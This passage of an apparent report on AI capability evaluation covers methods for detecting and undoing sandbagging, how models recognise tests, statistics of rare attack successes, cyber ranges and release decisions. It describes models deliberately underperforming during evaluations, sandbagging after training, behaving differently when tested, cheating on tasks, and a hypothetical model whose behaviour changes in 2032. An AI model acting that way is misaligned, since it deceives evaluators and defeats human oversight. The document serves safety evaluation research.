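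Demonstrations and reinforcement learning may work best together. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, a 2026 study, reports that the combination reliably recovered hidden ability in mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive programming, even when the supervisors were weaker than the model. The supervisors were GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1-8B, and the sandbagging model was the much stronger gpt-oss-120b, according to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb during safety evaluations*. A likely reason for the result is that demonstrations get the model to make some decent attempts, which reinforcement learning can then improve beyond the demonstrator's level.

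### Whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or teaches it

The main objection to fine-tuning is that it may teach a model to do the task rather than reveal what it could already do. Tic-tac-toe in AISI's game is a clear case, because the opponent always played the same way. A model could win every time by repeating the one game it had seen, and most models' scores rose to nearly 100%. Oak's result is harder to interpret. Its password raised its hacking score by 13 points, and the demonstration raised it by about 35. The difference of about 22 points came from new learning, from ability that ordinary elicitation had missed, or both.

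Using very few demonstrations limits how much a model can learn, but the tic-tac-toe result shows that even one can be enough. Another control is to train on some tasks and test on different ones, so that memorised solutions don't help. Redwood illustrates the drawback with ten dangerous tasks, five for training and five for testing. If the model holds back on only one task, and that task is in the test half, the training doesn't address the withholding it is supposed to remove.

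Evaluators can also give the same training to a comparison model that they trust. If the comparison model gains 10 points and the tested model gains 35, ordinary learning is less likely to explain the whole difference. The comparison works best when the two models are about equally capable. For a frontier model, the nearest match is probably an earlier model from the same developer, which might also withhold capabilities.

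Some methods recover ability without giving the model any examples to learn from. Attention heads are the components of a model that pass information between parts of a text. Niyigaba and colleagues looked for heads whose activity became less coordinated when they told a model to underperform. Switching off the most affected heads raised Mistral-24B's accuracy on MMLU from 24% to 53%, while switching off random heads left it at 22%. Switching off heads can't have taught the model any facts. But the method requires comparing honest and underperforming behaviour, and evaluators of an unknown model may not be able to produce either on demand.

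As a last control, evaluators can test the method by planting a hidden ability in a copy of the model they are testing and seeing whether their training recovers it. If they recover ten out of ten planted abilities, they can be 95% confident that the method works at least 74% of the time on abilities hidden in the same way. Redwood warns that a model that sandbags naturally might use a different mechanism. The test also works only for abilities that evaluators can already bring out, because they need to know the full score to tell whether they have recovered it.

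These controls suggest the following readings.

| Gain in the tested model | Gain in the comparison model | Planted ability recovered? | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Small | Yes | The model held back, or earlier elicitation missed the ability |
| Large | Large | Yes | Mostly learning, or poor elicitation of both models |
| Small | Small | Yes | Some evidence that the ability is absent |
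| Small | Small or large | No | The method failed, so the result shows little |

None of these results proves sandbagging. Accusing a model of it requires further evidence, such as reasoning in which the model plans to fail. An evaluator who claims that a model lacks an ability should use the highest score obtained by any method, whatever caused the increase.

That may be too cautious if users can't fine-tune the model and attackers can't steal its weights, because an ability that only training could add then isn't available for misuse.

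### Recovering withheld ability on long tasks

Good demonstrations are hardest to get for the tasks that matter most. Sixteen demonstrations of a 40-hour task would take an expert 640 hours, or nearly four months of full-time work. Evaluators could use transcripts from another model, but if that model is weaker, training on them may recover only part of the withheld ability. For open-ended research, Taylor and colleagues think ideal demonstrations may be impossible to produce.

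Human demonstrations may also be a poor guide to how a model works best. Redwood notes that agents on RE-Bench checked their score about eight times as often as people did. A model that learned to copy people might do worse than before. Taylor and colleagues similarly worry that training a reasoning model on another model's transcripts could degrade its own style of working.

A cheaper approach is to train on easier tasks of the same kind. In Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments, training on mathematics problems at one difficulty level also recovered performance at other levels. If this held for agentic work, demonstrations of 1-hour hacking tasks might unlock performance on 16-hour ones. But the approach could fail. Oak's lock covered one narrow kind of task, and training on anything else did not remove it. The demonstrations should therefore match the harder tasks as closely as possible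 in everything except length.

### Whether models recognise tests

All of these methods work less well if a model can tell when someone is testing or training it. MATS, a research programme that took part in the 2026 study of weak supervisors, says the method relies on models being unable to distinguish training from deployment. Models that could tell the difference were able to perform well during training and continue sandbagging afterwards.

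Jang and colleagues cite research from 2025 in which frontier models could detect that they were being evaluated, and Taylor and colleagues cite evidence that models sometimes behave differently when they detect this. There is much less evidence on whether recognising a test changes a model's capability score. The model might ignore the fact, hold back or try harder. GPT-5.6 Sol's frequent cheating looks more like an attempt to score higher than to hold back, although a model could try to score higher on most tasks and still hold back on a few.

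Evaluators could measure how much recognising a test changes a model's scores by running each task in two versions, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary work. The versions would have to be equally difficult and give the model the same tools. If the scores differed consistently, evaluators would use the higher one. If they didn't, the model might have recognised both versions as tests, so evaluators would also have to check whether the model's reasoning mentioned being tested.

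This comparison would need about 130 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference, assuming the evaluator runs each task once in each version and the model always passes, sometimes passes and always fails tasks in the same proportions as GPT-5. Repeated runs would reduce that number. METR's January 2026 set is large enough as a whole, but it has far too few tasks of 8 hours or more. An evaluator could therefore find out whether a model holds back on tests in general without learning whether it does so on the longest tasks.

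## Judging what lies above the reliable range

Tasks, human completion times and good demonstrations are all scarce at the top of the difficulty scale, but evaluators still need some way to judge the abilities they can't measure well. A model can do harm without being reliable. Someone who attacks hospital networks a hundred times may need only one success, yet a model that succeeds 1% of the time would look incapable in an ordinary test. The available methods are all indirect, and several tend to make a model look safer than it is.

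### How rare successes add up

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. An evaluator who ran the same model 30 times would see no successes 74% of the time. After 30 straight failures, the true success rate could still be as high as 9.5% at 95% confidence, and that bound applies only to the elicitation the evaluator used.

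| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Suppose an evaluator wants to show that an attacker with 100 attempts has at most a 1% chance of succeeding. The success rate per attempt then has to be below about 0.01%, and establishing that with 95% confidence takes roughly 30,000 attempts without a success. AISI's 50-million-token cyber runs cost $10 each on average. At that price, the evaluator would spend $300,000 to test one task with one setup, while the attacker would spend $1,000 on 100 attempts.

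The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which they often aren't. Models tend to pass or fail the same task every time, so an average success rate of 1% might mean that the model always beats one target in a hundred and never beats the others. An attacker who wants one particular target would then gain nothing by retrying. An attacker willing to extort any hospital could try a hundred of them and have about a 63% chance of at least one success.

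Failed attempts may also limit an attacker's ability to try again. If each failure has a 5% chance of alerting defenders, who then shut the attacker out for good, an attacker with a 1% success rate per attempt has a 0.01/(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05), or 17%, chance of ever succeeding, even with unlimited time. In laboratory work, a failure can use up weeks and scarce materials, so a hundred attempts may be unrealistic. Rare successes are therefore most worrying for attacks that use little time and material, are unlikely to alert defenders, and can be repeated against many targets.

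### Partial credit on AISI's attack ranges

When a model seldom or never finishes a task, evaluators can still measure how far it gets. AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" suits this well because its 32 steps lead from initial reconnaissance to full network takeover. AISI estimates the whole attack would take a person 20 hours.

In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the original version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 and never finished. The newer version later finished twice as often.

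An evaluator who had only the Opus 4.6 result would have known that the model got halfway on average, but not how close it was to being able to finish. If all 32 steps were equally hard and a single failure ended the attempt, an average of 16 steps would imply a 22% chance of completing the range. At that rate, there would be a 9% chance of no completions in 10 attempts, which is what happened with Opus 4.6. For the first version of Mythos Preview, the same calculation gives a 46% completion rate, but AISI observed 30%. The samples are small, but both results suggest that a few hard steps stop most attempts. A model that learned to get past one of them could go from never finishing to finishing often, with little warning from its average number of steps.

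Mythos Preview's results show how abrupt this can be. It completed roughly 220 steps across ten attempts, 96 of them in the three attempts it finished. Its seven failed attempts therefore averaged only about 18 steps, barely more than Opus 4.6's average.

Scores on the range also depend on the token budget. AISI gave the strongest models up to 100 million tokens per attempt. The first version of Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit, and AISI expected it to get further with more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens, but that the newer version of Mythos Preview had levelled off at an average that was high but short of the full number of steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had also levelled off, apparently because it had reached the limit of its ability. Evaluators therefore have to interpret a flat curve together with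 the number of steps completed.

Partial credit also misleads when an early step keeps a model from reaching the skill that the evaluator wants to test. AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", focuses on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview failed to complete it because it got stuck in sections that involved ordinary office IT, so the result didn't test its ability to attack industrial controls. AISI warned that the failure didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. A newer version did complete the range, but it may have improved at both parts, so its success doesn't show whether the first version already had the industrial skills.

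Because neither range is defended, a model also isn't penalized for setting off security alerts. AISI is planning ranges with monitoring and real-time incident response. Until those exist, completing a range is good evidence that a model can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but much weaker evidence that it can attack harder targets.

### Starting the model partway through

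One remedy for the "Cooling Tower" problem is to start the model beyond the point where it gets stuck. Phuong and colleagues proposed such a method in 2024. They divided a task into milestones and started the model from a prepared state at each one, as if it had already completed the earlier ones. They multiplied the success rates at each milestone to estimate the success rate for the whole task.

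Testing each milestone separately can take far fewer runs than testing the whole task. If a task has four milestones and the model passes each 10% of the time, an evaluator who tested only complete attempts would need about 10,000 runs to see one success. With 100 runs at each milestone, 400 in all, the evaluator could typically estimate the overall success rate to within a factor of 2.

The product is correct only if the model has to pass every milestone in the chosen order. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested this on ten multistep tasks, mostly with GPT-4o. They ran each task 100 times from start to finish and 100 times from each milestone. When they counted a run as successful only if the model gave the right answer at every milestone in order, just one task's actual success rate fell outside the estimated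 interval. When they judged runs by the final answer alone, seven of the ten fell outside, and the estimates were consistently too low.

The models found routes that the milestones left out. Højmark and colleagues deliberately picked tasks in which each part depends on the one before, so the error would probably be larger for work with many possible routes, such as debugging a large program or breaking into a real network.

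A model that fails every run at every milestone is harder to judge. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) analysed a result from Phuong and colleagues' tests, in which two early Gemini models failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. They calculated that if the true success rate is the same at all four milestones, this record is compatible with a rate of up to 8.8%, at 97.5% confidence.

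The chance that an attacker eventually gets through all four milestones then depends on how much progress a failure erases. Count each try at a single milestone as one attempt. If every failure sends the model back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row, and the chance of finishing within *B* attempts is roughly *Bp*⁴ when *p* is small. If the model keeps its progress, it needs only four successes in total, and the chance is roughly (*Bp*)⁴/24 when *Bp* is small. The table shows the results for the same forty failures. Its last column uses exact probabilities because the second approximation is inaccurate at 100 attempts.

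| After a failure | Attempts for which the risk stays below 1% | Chance of finishing within 100 attempts at 8.8% per milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Back to the beginning | 185 | about 0.5% |
| Progress kept | 10 | 98% |

Many cyberattacks are closer to the second row. An intruder who has stolen a working password usually still has it after the next step fails. Defenders can push an attack toward the first row by changing passwords and rebuilding machines, but only when they notice something.

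Both rows are valid only under two conditions, which the test can't check. The attack must have no shortcut around a milestone, and the model's chance of success must never be higher in the real attack than it was from the prepared state, whatever happened earlier in the attack. A shared cause can break the second condition. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of working out how a network is organised, and every later step succeeds if it does and fails if it doesn't. Tests from fresh starts would show a 10% success rate at each of two milestones, which suggests a 1% chance of passing both in two attempts, when the real chance is 10%.

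### Letting an expert choose the next step

For tasks that a model can't complete even from milestones, Phuong and colleagues used expert help. At each step, the model produces several possible actions, and the evaluator ranks them by how likely the model was to produce them. An expert goes down the list and picks the first that seems to make progress. The further down the expert has to go, the more the method lowers the estimate of what the model could do alone. A choice at position *i* multiplies the estimated success rate by

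$$\frac{1}{i(i+1)}$$

If the expert takes the first suggestion, the factor is ½. Højmark and colleagues point out that this is far too low when nearly all of the model's suggestions would have worked. On a ten-step task where the expert always takes the first suggestion, the method gives a success rate of 1 in 1,024, even if the model would nearly always have succeeded alone.

In their experiments on the same set of tasks, the estimates had little relation to the actual success rates and were always too low. They call the method unreliable for safety decisions. The error is particularly dangerous when the method is used to claim that a model can't do a task, because the penalty lowers the estimate with every step, and dangerous tasks tend to have many steps.

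Statistical theory suggests a better factor, which is the probability that the model would take the chosen action by itself, divided by the probability that the expert would choose it. An evaluator could approximate this by having the expert mark every workable suggestion instead of stopping at the first. If eight in ten were workable at each of the ten steps, the estimate would be 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, about a hundred times higher. Marking every suggestion takes much more of the expert's time, which already limits how widely evaluators can use the method.

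Expert-assisted runs can be worth doing even without a trustworthy probability, because they show where the model gets stuck and how much a knowledgeable user would have to add. This matters if the assumed attacker has some expertise.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from many samples

A model may refuse a dangerous request a thousand times and comply on the next attempt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such events from tests that produced no harmful answers. For each request, they estimated the probability that the model would give a harmful answer. That probability can be one in a million for one request and one in ten thousand for another, although a single sample from either would almost certainly be harmless.

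They then looked at how the highest probability grows as the number of requests increases. Let *p* be the probability for the riskiest request among *n*. They found that

$$-\ln p \approx C\,n^{-k}$$

where the evaluator estimates *C* and *k* from the ten riskiest requests in the test. Every tenfold increase in *n* then shrinks −ln *p* by the same factor. In an invented example with two measured values, the forecast would run as follows.

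| Number of requests | Riskiest request succeeds | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 time in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 time in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 time in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 time in 60 | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues applied the method to requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to make forecasts for as many as 90,000, and these were within a factor of 10 of the true value 72% of the time. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from typical requests instead of the riskiest ones.

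A factor of 10 is a large error for a safety decision, and small measurement errors grow with extrapolation. In the invented example, if the riskiest of 1,000 requests succeeded 1 time in 20,000 instead of 1 time in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 requests would fall from 1 in 60 to about 1 in 160.

The method also assumes that requests in deployment resemble those in the test and that attackers don't learn from their failures. But real attackers adapt, and conditions can change in ways no one tested. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk about research at the Alignment Research Center, Hilton (2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Sampling its answers before then would not reveal the later change. Hilton argues that studying a model's internal workings is more promising for such cases, although the experiments he presented used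 very small models.

For most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one specific harmful text, which they could calculate from the model without sampling. A long agentic task has no single text to measure, because a model can complete it through countless sequences of actions. To find out whether the model succeeds 1 time in 10,000, an evaluator would have to run the task tens of thousands of times. This kind of forecasting is therefore better suited to estimating how often a model's refusals fail than to measuring what it can do in a week of work.

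### Precursor tasks and trends across models

Evaluators can also use tasks that they measure well to judge what lies above the reliable range. If a model fails a task that the harm requires, that is evidence that it can't cause the harm, but a pass doesn't establish that it can. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* notes that models commonly do well on individual tasks, such as writing code or analysing a network, but fail when they have to put them in sequence or recover from their own mistakes.

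AISI's results have the same pattern. The first version of Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks but completed the 32-step range only 30% of the time. No model could do any of those expert tasks before April 2025, and none completed the range until Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. In this case, the simpler tasks gave about a year's warning. A developer that had used failure on the expert tasks as its evidence that a model couldn't carry out a full attack would have needed other evidence during that year.

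Evaluators can use trends across models to estimate how long such a gap will last. This requires no measurement of the dangerous task, but it assumes that the next model will improve on the last one by about as much as earlier models did. That assumption can quickly go wrong. AISI revised its doubling time from 8 months to 4.7, which raised the expected growth over a year from 2.8 times to 5.9 times, and the next models improved even faster than that.

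Results from different groups can still support each other. AISI calculated from METR's data that 80% horizons on software tasks had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, close to its own figure for cyber tasks. METR's November 2026 update suggests growth has stayed fast on longer tasks. This agreement makes a general slowdown less likely, but it can't show that a particular new model is on the trend.

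### Decisions made on incomplete evidence

METR had to make such a judgement in November 2025, when it found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and its likely successors over the next six months posed a low risk. METR argued that even a model at its projected upper limit of 20 hours would be unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold or to sustain itself outside human control.

To work ten times as fast, AI researchers could spend at most a tenth of the usual time on each piece of work. METR estimated that reviewing and correcting an agent's code in detail often takes longer than that, so a tenfold gain would need almost full automation with very little oversight. Models that fail half of their 20-hour tasks seemed far from this. METR had also found that agents generally do worse in messy real settings than on benchmarks. Agents that could solve hour-long programming problems still made catastrophic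 errors when stocking a vending machine.

This is a good way to reason about the range above the tests, because the conclusion can hold even if the horizon estimate is far off. METR tested this by counting cheating as success and also removing the faulty tasks, which raised the estimate from 2 hours 42 minutes to 5 hours 15 minutes and the upper end of the interval to 17.4 hours, still below 20. The direct evidence was weaker. The model failed all five attempts at each of two software projects that METR expected to take a person more than 20 hours, but five failures on a project are compatible with a success rate of up to 45%.

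Other parts of the case relied on trust. METR searched 81 transcripts of the model's reasoning for signs of sandbagging and found none, but acknowledged that this evidence was weak. Besides its unverified assurances about elicitation, OpenAI told METR, also without verification, that it had not suppressed the model's relevant abilities and knew of no evidence contradicting the results.

Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, partly tested the projection. Its horizon was at least 16 hours, above METR's worst case of about 13 hours for OpenAI's models that month. This doesn't refute METR's finding, which covered only OpenAI's models and used an older task set. But that worst case would have been too low for the industry as a whole, so a government could not safely have used it to judge what any AI company might soon have.

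OpenAI's decision on GPT-5.6 was closer. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates the models "High" in cybersecurity but not "Critical", the highest level in OpenAI's framework. The two stronger models, Sol and Terra, could find vulnerabilities and build parts of exploits, but in testing they failed to carry out complete attacks on hardened targets without human help. The rating therefore depends on failures at the last and hardest stage, where failures are least informative. A model that can already do the earlier steps may need only a better scaffold or a larger budget to complete an attack.

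In August 2026, OpenAI said that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra. This is a different kind of finding from the one for GPT-5.6. A developer can reach it without demonstrating an attack, once it no longer has a convincing argument that the model can't carry one out. OpenAI still released the model, which was publicly available by the time of METR's November update. Failing to rule out a capability therefore doesn't necessarily prevent release, but the decision then depends on the model's safeguards rather than its ability.

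Anthropic had applied this standard to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections. It had not established that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, but said it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for every earlier model. Anthropic could act on that doubt before the evidence was complete because the safeguards didn't prevent the release.

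These decisions treat uncertainty differently partly because some were further from the threshold than others. The limit METR projected was well below the level that worried it, so METR could leave much unmeasured and still reach a conclusion. Near the threshold, the same uncertainty is enough to stop an evaluator from claiming that a model lacks the capability. METR's judgement of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had no usable horizon, fell between these two cases.

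### What precaution costs

Precaution can burden the people it is meant to protect. OpenAI reports that the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models, but also inconvenience legitimate users. Its tests suggest that GPT-5.6 is better at finding and fixing weaknesses than at exploiting them in real attacks. Restricting such a model too tightly would slow defenders, who could otherwise repair their systems before more capable attackers arrive. OpenAI therefore offers broad access but reserves the most sensitive capabilities for trusted defenders.

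Critics also dispute whether developers overstate the danger. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, Anthropic considered Mythos Preview so dangerous that it launched an initiative costing more than $100 million to secure critical software. Sceptics reply that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that releasing GPT-5.5 didn't lead to a catastrophe. This is a fair objection to the most alarming predictions, but one release without a catastrophe is weak evidence about rare events, for the same reason that 30 failed runs are. Safeguards or early repairs may also have prevented some attacks.

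A simple comparison makes the trade-off clearer. Let *q* be the probability that the model has the dangerous ability, *L* the expected loss from releasing such a model without extra safeguards, *s* the share of that loss that the safeguards would prevent, and *C* their cost. The safeguards are worth having if

$$q > \frac{C}{s \times L}$$

Suppose safeguards cost $50 million and would prevent half of the $10 billion loss expected if the model has the dangerous capability. They are worthwhile if the chance that it does is more than 1%. For a model that can already do most of an attack, few evaluators could honestly put the chance below 1%, because improved elicitation has added so much capability in the past.

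But the same formula can justify almost any precaution. With an expected loss of $1 trillion, the required probability falls to 0.01%, and no feasible test could show that a model is below that. A developer that followed this rule would apply every precaution to every model, so its evaluations would no longer affect the decision. The figures for *q* and *L* are also largely guesses, so two reasonable people can reach opposite conclusions from the same tests.

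The better response is to be more cautious about decisions the developer can't easily undo. Limiting access for a month while evaluators rerun the hardest tasks with a larger budget does relatively little harm, and the developer can lift the limit if the results are reassuring. Publishing the weights can't be undone, so the same doubt should count much more heavily against it. A developer that imposes a precaution because it can't rule out a capability should also say what evidence would be enough to lift it. For a cyber model, that might be repeated failure on a defended range, even after a team had given the model its full token budget, trained it on similar tasks and started it past every step where it got stuck.
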